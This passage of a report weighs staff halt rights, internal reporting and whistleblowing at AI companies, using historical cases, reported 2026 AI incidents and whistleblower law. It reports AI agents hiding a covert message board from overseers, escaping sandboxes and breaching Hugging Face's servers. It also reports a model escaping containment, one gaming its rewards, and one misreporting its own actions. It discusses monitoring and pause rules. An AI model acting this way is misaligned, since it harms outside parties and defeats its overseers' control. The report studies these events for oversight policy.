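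Stubben and Welch compared companies by how heavily staff used internal hotlines. According to a summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), an increase in use of one standard deviation (a typical gap between one company and the average) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. For material lawsuits over the next three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. The published paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, covers more than 1,000 listed US companies and also links heavier use to fewer and smaller government fines.

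Accounts of the result on outside complaints differ. According to the blog, the researchers found no evidence that heavier hotline use went with more reports to regulators. NAVEX's *Strength in Numbers* (2018) reports that companies with busier hotlines later had fewer complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that receives whistleblower reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud. The blog's more modest account is safer to rely on because NAVEX sells hotlines.

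Neither version shows that hotlines cause the difference. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less. On the other hand, companies with more serious misconduct should have more internal reports and more lawsuits, which would make hotlines look worse than they are, yet companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits. The results give an executive some reason to doubt that a busy internal channel leads people to go to the regulator, but they are weak evidence about an AI company where one halted launch could cost millions.

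These comparisons do not test whether leaks make employees quieter. Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, whose work NAVEX cites in another article, found that companies with more external whistleblowing later faced more lawsuits and performed worse. The disclosures may have hurt the companies, or people may go outside when a company is already in trouble. The finding does not show what staff told each other afterwards. A better test would compare hotline reports at a company before and after a press leak with reports at similar companies that had no leak. Even then, a fall in reports could be hard to interpret, since managers often respond to a leak by hunting for its source, and the hunt might frighten people more than the leak did.

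### Whether the secrecy came first

Critics of the companies think this argument reverses cause and effect. OpenAI's ban on criticism was years old when Vox reported it in May 2024, so the story cannot have caused it. The publicity led OpenAI to drop the ban within days and publish its policy on raising concerns that October. The disclosure clearly widened what people could say, although it concerned a contract and revealed no technical secrets.

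Before the quarrel over leaks in autumn 2026, OpenAI had also limited what outsiders could see. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August, several days before the article in The Information. A letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit and allowed data on only one week of the rogue operation. These limits are weaker evidence than the exit agreements, because OpenAI had suffered other leaks since 2024 and may have had those in mind.

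Companies have also guarded information that could hardly help a competitor. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Employees have also complained about limits on research. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI disputes a similar complaint that another researcher made later, and says it has expanded its economic research.

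Such secrecy could lead to leaks by making internal channels look useless or unsafe. One insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Transformer's reporter found that whistleblowers had usually raised a concern informally, often more than once, before they tried an official channel and then the press, which would fit this explanation.

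Both sides could be right, because secrecy and leaks can each lead to more of the other. A company hides its test results, an employee who cannot get an answer leaks one, and the company hides more. Who can stop this cycle then matters more than who started it. The company can stop it by answering the employee, but an employee who stays silent has no assurance that the company will share its logs.

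### Public warnings and reports to authorities

Most of the harm this argument describes comes from disclosure to the press. A company limits who can read its internal documents partly because rivals read newspapers, and the engineer's colleague guards his words because he doesn't want to see them quoted. A confidential report to a regulator with a duty to keep secrets gives rivals no information and doesn't publish anyone's words. The colleague may still be less candid, because an inspector might interview him about what he did. But an executive cannot sensibly refuse staff a right to halt work for fear of such reports, since staff can already make them without that right.

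OpenAI's policy groups Congress with regulators, but legislators often work in public, through hearings and open letters such as Senator Blumenthal's. An engineer who writes to a senator may therefore start a public campaign without meaning to. If she wants to protect her colleagues' trust, she would do better to go first to a regulator or technical body that keeps its files confidential.

Public warnings also vary in how much they reveal. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 statement calling for tools to slow AI development. The statement revealed no test results or private conversations, so a company seems to have little reason to restrict access to its logs over it. The argument is much stronger against someone who publishes a colleague's messages or an account of how a model got around its limits. Even an employee who decides she must go to the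 press can usually choose what to hand over. She can tell a reporter that a required test has no result without passing on the message in which a colleague admitted forgetting it, and that colleague may then still answer her honestly the next time she asks.

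## Whether a warning stops dangerous work in time

The case for relying on warnings instead of halts depends largely on how quickly a warning stops dangerous work. Past cases give some evidence if they are compared on the same points: who wanted to stop the work, who refused, who outside the organization knew, how long the work continued, and what ended it. The Challenger launch, the Millstone nuclear plant and Boeing's 737 production line are well documented because official investigators could demand documents and testimony. Most of the evidence about AI in 2026 comes from the AI companies themselves.

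### The night before the Challenger launch

In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, came close to stopping a launch. They were worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' sections. Cold makes rubber stiff, and the worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had come on the coldest flight so far, when the joint was at about 53°F. The forecast for Challenger's launch on 28 January was more than 20 degrees colder. On a conference call that began at 8.45 the evening before, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

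For about two hours this advice had the effect of a halt. George Hardy, a senior NASA manager, said the advice appalled him but he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. His colleague Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer. One of them, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. Thiokol faxed its approval at 11.45 pm. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

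Nobody outside NASA and its contractor is known to have heard of the dispute before the launch, which came about 15 hours after the call began. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's top launch officials had not known of Thiokol's original advice or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known. A rule that anyone who overrides a safety objection must tell the final decision-makers might therefore have saved the crew, and there was enough time for it to work. A call to a newspaper at midnight seems much less likely to have stopped the launch by half past eleven the next morning.

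An outside warning might have done more good earlier. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had written to his managers the previous July that the O-ring problem could cost lives, and six months would have been long enough for a senator or a reporter to start asking questions about the joint. The danger built up slowly but became urgent in a single evening, and by then only someone who could hold the launch could help.

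### Nearly four years at Millstone

George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, found in 1992 that the company was violating the licence for one of its reactors. At each refuelling, staff at Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Connecticut moved all of the reactor's fuel into a storage pool, although the plant's safety analysis was based on normally moving only about a third. They also moved it sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed, while it was hotter. If the cooling system failed, the pool might boil.

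Galatis spent a long time trying to persuade his managers that there was a problem to report. He eventually went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission himself, but its staff had known about the practice for years without stopping it, as the commission's inspector general found. In August 1995 Galatis and a campaign group petitioned the commission to suspend the reactor's licence.

Unit 1 shut down that November for a scheduled refuelling. In December the commission told the company that, before restarting, it would have to show how it would keep to its licence. This requirement effectively halted the reactor, about three years and nine months after Galatis first raised the matter. *Time* magazine put him on its cover in March 1996, four months after the shutdown, so the story cannot have caused it, though it may have helped to keep up the pressure. Millstone's other two reactors were also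 off by the end of that month. The commission later insisted on voting before any of the three could restart, and Unit 1 never ran again.

Galatis's warning worked, though slowly, because the commission that received it had the power to keep a reactor shut down. The timing also helped the commission, since forbidding a restart is easier than ordering a shutdown. Because no accident happened at the pool, nobody can show that the delay put anyone in serious danger or that the stop prevented a disaster.

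### The 737 production line

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the Boeing factory in Renton, Washington, that builds the 737. On 9 June 2018 he emailed the general manager of the 737 programme and recommended stopping the production line because workers were exhausted, parts were arriving late and unfinished aircraft were piling up. He wrote that for the first time in his life he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. They met in July. By Pierson's account, he said he had seen the military stop operations for less, and the general manager replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Production continued, and Pierson retired that August.

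A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive and board, and after the second he took his concerns to federal authorities. Regulators around the world had grounded the MAX within days of the second crash. Pierson testified to Congress on 11 December 2019, and five days later Boeing announced it would suspend MAX production from January.

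Boeing stopped the line nineteen months after Pierson asked for a pause, because of the grounding that followed the crashes. It explained that it had about 400 finished aircraft in storage that it could not deliver, and the regulator was in no hurry to let them fly. This explanation fits the facts better than the one the two dates alone might suggest, that Pierson's testimony stopped the line.

The stop Pierson wanted might not have saved the passengers. The House transportation committee's 2020 report blamed the crashes mainly on flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and on how Boeing and its regulator had handled it. Pierson believes that factory defects contributed, and investigators have disagreed about whether they did in the Ethiopian crash. A month's pause in June 2018 would have given tired workers time to catch up, but it would not have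 changed the software unless someone had used the time to look for that fault.

### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

The most detailed timeline for an AI company covers the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the breach back to 12 May. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but one left a note for the others in an internal service that supplies software packages. Other agents found they could do the same and began using the service as a message board. They also worked out how to reach the internet through it.

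In late May a team at OpenAI noticed several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not mention anyone on the team asking for a stop, and the team's findings did not reach the leaders who handled the next incident.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call traced it to agents using the board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents overloaded the service and it went down. The security team rebuilt it by 8 July, which happened to wipe the board, and the company resumed its evaluations. The agents had a new board and internet access the same day. On 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

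Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, announced it publicly on 16 July. The announcement did not stop OpenAI's runs, which continued for three more days because OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own agents. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July after a separate security alert, made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

Somebody at OpenAI evidently had the authority to stop the evaluation on 27 June and judged that it could continue. If every employee had had the right to halt work, more people could have stopped it, including the team that saw the board in late May. But by OpenAI's account nobody yet understood what the board meant, so the team had as little reason to call a halt as to alert a regulator.

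OpenAI has since changed what happens when responders are unsure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour by a model. For the most serious alerts, the company expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop. The activity they had found was real, so if the alarm had counted as one of the most serious, the evaluation would have stopped two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

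This is the closest any AI company has publicly come to a halt right, and it gives the decision to staff below the executives. However, a monitor's alert triggers it, not an employee's objection. The engineer who finds no record of a required test could not use it, because a skipped test triggers no alert. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but it did not name those people in its announcement.

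OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Even if the responders had used their full 30 minutes, they would have had about 23 hours left. No warning to an outsider in these cases led to a stop within a day.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the training pauses

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government for tools to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text and reports 1,224 signatures by the next day. One count on the evening of publication found 546 signatures from Anthropic, or about one in ten of its staff. It found 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, much smaller shares of those companies' staff.

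The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for any company to stop work now. They said every company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Their employers agreed with them, so they were not warning the public about those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, Axios reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who shares the formal power to hold back a model there, signed it.

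Within five weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed pauses in training, and some people in the industry saw a connection to the letter. One signatory, an OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

The letter is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's pause, which had already begun when the letter came out. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this pause only on 18 August, but Altman had already said on a podcast that the company had paused training, and Mowshowitz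 cited that remark the day after the letter came out. The letter could have affected how long the pause lasted or how OpenAI described it. As Mowshowitz pointed out, the company's statements from then on repeatedly use the word "pacing".

As evidence for slowing down, OpenAI cited the breach and a new model, Astra, which had no part in the breach but seemed able to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing development at that level. In its public accounts, OpenAI describes the pause as a company decision and does not mention any employee who asked for it. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who explained the pause to reporters, had also signed the letter. His signature and the pause may well have had the same cause.

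The pause was also limited, because customer products and some research continued. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August under new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's pause came after the letter, or at least the company disclosed it later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own evaluations. It had also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. The company said it did this because Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in several incidents. It reported three of them on 30 July, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another on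 4 August. The company mentions the letter as part of the wider discussion, not as the reason for the pause, and names no employee who objected.

According to Anthropic, an outside disclosure contributed to its pause. OpenAI's announcement of its breach on 21 July prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations, and Anthropic reported the three incidents nine days later. A private halt at OpenAI could not have prompted that investigation. This supports the view that disclosure can address dangers that an internal halt cannot, although OpenAI itself made this disclosure and no employee had to take a risk to release the information.

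Commercial self-interest may explain much of the rest. Joshua Saxe, whose comment Mowshowitz quotes, thought OpenAI had paused because models that attack their own company's systems are a liability to it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). If he is right, the company stopped partly because it feared losing its staff, who could have this influence without halting work or disclosing anything. But Freedman is an outsider, and Altman gave a different reason, that the unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably pursue the goals their developers intended.

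OpenAI paused training again in late September. Its incident report links the pause to an internal model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. That timing could mislead readers about the cause. If the pause began when the company announced it, about five days passed between the escape and the pause.

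The signatories addressed their letter to the US government, which has not slowed anything down at their request. In late September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Employees have had more success when they publicly opposed a particular project. After widespread staff protest, Google did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2019, though Palantir took over the work. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* describes how later letters failed. In 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 from OpenAI opposed certain military uses of their models, and over 600 at Google asked its chief executive to refuse classified work, but the companies signed the deals anyway. The Maven staff had a renewal date to aim at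 and months to organise, advantages that employees lack when a test was skipped that same evening.

### The release that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Among the stops of that year, this is the one where reports most directly mention staff concerns. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision by saying that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over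 Safety Concerns*).

The public accounts do not establish who made the decision or what "raised concerns" meant. The researchers may have run the tests, passed on poor results and found that everyone agreed, or some of them may have had to fight a launch team that wanted to go ahead. Either way, the internal report worked before the release, and nobody is known to have needed to go to a journalist or use a right to halt work. The case is good evidence that an internal report can be enough when senior managers accept the test results, but it is little guide to what would have happened if they had not.

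OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny that week, so it is hard to credit the internal process alone. It had just paused training for the second time. On 28 September, the day the Journal's story appeared, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair amount of credit but argues that no private company should make such a decision alone, because waiting loses it money and may let rivals overtake it.

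On 1 September, before GPT-6 Astra was released, The Information published a story about monitoring the model, which was out by 28 September. The story is the closest thing in 2026 to a public warning about a particular launch, and it did not prevent the launch. It is an imperfect comparison, because nobody has established who the source was or whether that person wanted the launch stopped. OpenAI also maintained that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and it may have been right.

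### How the delays compare

The table measures each delay from the earliest date on which someone asked for a stop or an alarm was visible to staff. A different starting point would change some figures. If the count began with Boisjoly's memo, for example, the Challenger warning would come six months before the accident.

| Case | Warning or alarm | Time until the harm | Time until the work stopped | What stopped it |
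|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers' advice on the evening before launch | 15 hours | Never held | The accident itself |
| Millstone Unit 1 | Galatis's first complaint, 1992 | No accident | About 3 years 9 months | A regulator's condition on restarting |
| 737 production | Pierson's email, June 2018 | Under 5 months to the first crash | 19 months | The grounding after the second crash |
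| OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluation | Alarm of 27 June 2026 | 14 days | 22 days | A later security alert |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns, date unknown | No release | Before the planned release | OpenAI, after poor test results |

AI work mostly happens on the shorter of these timescales. The agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers three days after OpenAI rebuilt its software service on 8 July. An internal deployment can be under way within hours, as in the engineer's case. A large training run lasts weeks or months, so an outside warning has a better chance of stopping it, but a regulator as slow as the one at Millstone would still be reviewing the complaint after the company had replaced the model several times.

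A company can sometimes undo part of a training run, unlike a shuttle launch. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. A warning that arrives three days late may therefore still be in time if the danger is a bad habit the model picked up in training, but it would be too late if the model had spent those days running on someone else's servers.

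The people who gave these warnings also asked for different things. The Challenger engineers wanted one launch to wait for warmer weather, a small request with an obvious end. Pierson wanted a factory to stop until it had caught up, and Galatis wanted a company to change how it refuelled its reactor. A manager finds it easier to grant a short stop with a clear condition for restarting, such as the engineer's request to wait for one missing test.

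### Halts that leave no public trace

All these cases are public because something went wrong or because a company chose to disclose them. An objection that works immediately usually leaves no public record. If the engineer's manager delays the launch until morning and the test finds no problem, there is no accident for anyone to investigate or report on.

This could make internal objections look much less effective than they are. For example, suppose employees at a company raise 100 serious objections in a year and managers stop the work in 90 of those cases. If outsiders hear about five of the ten failures but only two of the 90 successes, internal objections will appear to fail 71% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The distortion favours those who think that employees must go outside the company.

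Anthropic's own history suggests that such stops do happen. In February it threw away three days of training, and from April it froze all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and rewards from which a model learns) for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than one in ten of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them. It described this history in detail at the end of August, while explaining later incidents. Without those incidents, the public might have learned much less about the earlier stops. Anthropic also admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer than they should have been.

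Published cases can also make companies look more willing to pause than they are. A company has good reason to publicise a pause in training, especially when it is preparing to sell shares, as OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly were. It has less reason to disclose a request for a pause that it turned down. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who welcomed the pauses, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, not "just ad hoc decisions".

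Mistaken warnings are also missing from the record. Boisjoly is famous because he was right, but no case study covers an engineer who objected to a launch that then went well. Without such cases, nobody can work out how often managers are justified in overriding an objection. A company deciding how many people should hold a halt right needs that figure more than any other.

### Records that would settle the question

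A company could answer most of these questions by logging every serious objection, whether or not it led to a stop. Each entry would record when someone raised the concern, when it reached a person who could stop the work, what that person decided, and when the work stopped or went ahead. It should also record whether anyone outside the company knew, and what later tests showed about the danger. With a few hundred entries, a researcher could compare how quickly work stopped after an internal report, a halt and an outside warning. The entries for concerns that managers rejected would matter most, because those concerns are missing from the public cases.

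Employees probably go outside the company mainly with the disputes that managers are most determined to win, so outside warnings would look slow even if nothing else would have worked better. A fairer comparison would look at similar objections, such as missing tests before a launch, at companies where staff can halt the work and companies where they can't.

A few dated documents would be enough to show whether warnings led to the 2026 pauses. If OpenAI decided before 28 July to pause training, the letter did not cause the decision. If Anthropic's executives decided in the first days of August, their messages would show whether they discussed the letter. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the useful documents are the test reports and any message in which somebody first said that the release should not go ahead, along with the reply.

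Some of these documents may become public. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Anthropic says it has agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's own incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The transcripts show what the models did, but to find out whether anyone at Anthropic wanted to stop the evaluations sooner, METR would have to ask those employees and then publish their answers.

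## What the law protects: a warning, a refusal or a halt

No law in California, New York or the European Union clearly gives an employee of an AI company the power to stop a training run or a launch. Several laws protect employees who warn, though usually only if they tell particular people about particular dangers. A few protect employees who refuse to take part.

The table compares these laws with two federal proposals that Congress has not enacted: the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) and the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members published in June 2026. The last two rows are workplace-safety rules from outside the AI industry, included because they cover refusing and stopping work.

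| Law or proposal | Who it protects | Danger or wrongdoing | Who they may tell | Refusal | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | A breach of law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Yes, if the work would break the law | No |
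| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Yes, on the same grounds | No |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, authorities and, on conditions, the public | No | No |
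| Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act | Workers, contractors, former staff | The above, any breach of a legal duty, or danger to anyone's health or safety | The same | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees, contractors, former staff | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a poor response to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress, managers | No | No |
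| Great American AI Act (draft) | Employees of AI companies | Breaches of federal AI law | Recipients of lawful reports | No | No |
| US workplace-safety rule | Employees | Real danger of death or serious injury to the worker | The employer first, where possible | Yes | No |
| US offshore oil and gas rules | Everyone on a platform | Imminent danger | The regulator | Yes | Yes |

### California's threshold

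SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the California Labor Code, these incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An engineer whose job is to test models for such deception would be covered, but one who looks after the servers and happens to notice a gap in the test log might not be.

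*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Companies may read the definition of who is eligible generously. AIWI noticed that OpenAI lets all its staff use the anonymous channel for these concerns, and took this as a sign that the company regards everyone as covered. But a court hearing an unlawful dismissal claim against OpenAI would not have to agree.

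A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

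This is a high bar for somebody who has noticed a problem early. If an OpenAI employee had understood on 27 June 2026 that the company's agents might break into another company's servers, the statute's list of dangers would have included it, as an autonomous cyberattack. But she would also have needed reason to expect more than $1 billion in damage, or dozens of casualties, which few people would have predicted from a breach of Hugging Face. The legislature did not specify how likely the harm must be, so she would have had to guess whether a one in a thousand chance counts as material.

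The second ground, a breach of SB 53 itself, is probably more useful. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework requires a test before internal deployment and the company deploys without running it, the company has arguably broken state law, even if nobody meant to skip the test. The employee then doesn't have to show that 50 people might be hurt. But the company writes the framework, and if it removes the test, the employee loses this ground.

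SB 53 also turns part of the 2024 letter's second principle into law. Large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share summaries of reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide. Employers must give staff written notice of these rights once a year. Directors may therefore wait up to three months to hear of a concern, and an independent organisation will hear of it only if someone reports it there.

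An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. If she shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. These rules protect her position at work but do not affect the model.

### When an EU employee may tell the public

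The EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 gives the strongest protection for public warnings of any law in the table. A worker may go to an authority without telling the company first. She may go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she first reported internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. OpenAI's appendix for European staff is more generous than the directive because it allows them to go public after an unanswered internal report alone. Member states may also adopt more generous rules.

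She may skip these steps if she has reasonable grounds to fear retaliation, the destruction of evidence, or an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Under the directive, an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage counts as such a danger. OpenAI's appendix lists the same three exceptions.

The directive comes close to the letter's fourth principle and goes further on secrecy, because a worker who meets its conditions may disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach. Whether a skipped test is a trade secret is unsettled, but this matters much less for a worker in Dublin than for one in San Francisco.

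The directive, however, protects only warnings about breaches of EU law in listed fields, whereas the signatories wanted protection for any risk-related concern. If an authority investigates and concludes with reasons that there was no breach, it has presumably taken appropriate action, so the directive would not protect an employee who published merely because she disagreed.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive to infringements of that act. On the same date, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, which include the large companies' main products. The Commission had opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. An employee who finds that her company misled the Commission about a released model now has a protected way to report it to a body that can enforce the rules.

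Article 87 applies less clearly to internal deployment. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble suggests that a company's purely internal use of its own model may also fall outside the rules if that use is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a coding model running only on its own servers meets these conditions. If the company is right, there is no infringement for Article 87 to cover.

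Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, which predates the directive and now implements it, fills much of the gap. It also covers any failure to meet a legal obligation and any danger to an individual's health or safety, even if the danger is legal and threatens only one person.

### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring a similar idea to the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Tech Policy Press points out that courts have not required a catastrophe for a warning to be protected. An employee who feared that a model would help criminals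 shut down one hospital's network, and that five patients might die, could plausibly meet this standard, though she would not meet California's standard for catastrophic risk.

The bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to respond to it appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, found no precedent for this condition in federal whistleblower law. They expect that courts would take years to settle its meaning, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. An engineer who wrote to a senator five minutes after finding the missing test would be especially exposed, because the company would have had no time to respond. She would be in a stronger position if a manager had first overridden a halt in writing, because the signed decision would be evidence of how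 the company responded. Under this condition, a warning is therefore safer at a company where employees have a right to halt work.

The bill protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or end the misconduct, but not to journalists or the public. Gitau and colleagues want to add protection for public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent, though two of the four, Ganz and Koch, advise against it in their guide for legislators.

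The bill also leaves out people at outside evaluation groups, because it covers only employees and independent contractors. These evaluators may see that a company has reported its test results selectively, but they work for their own organisation, often without a paid contract with the AI company.

An employee who wins a case would get her job back and double her lost pay, but that may not cover everything she lost. If she earns $300,000 a year and spends six months out of work, double back pay would be $300,000, while the shares she would have earned by staying could be worth millions. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled and want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

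In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. This was the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress usually passes that bill, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July over the war in Iran. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee's draft. The amendment is not known to have become law by early December.

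The Great American AI Act is further from enactment. Representative Jay Obernolte's office released it for comment before formal introduction (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Its two sponsors then introduced one part of it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's summary of that bill, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, risk assessments and incident reports but no whistleblower protection. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

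The larger draft would protect only employees who report breaches of federal AI law, and it would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists SB 53 among the laws this would probably affect most. California's general whistleblower law would survive, because the draft spares laws of general application. But if the state could no longer require companies to follow their safety frameworks, skipping a test might break no state law. An employee who reported the skipped test could then lose the general law's protection, unless the federal act imposed an equivalent duty. The draft would also require frameworks, so the employee's protection would depend largely on how the final text described compliance.

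### Reports that stay inside the company

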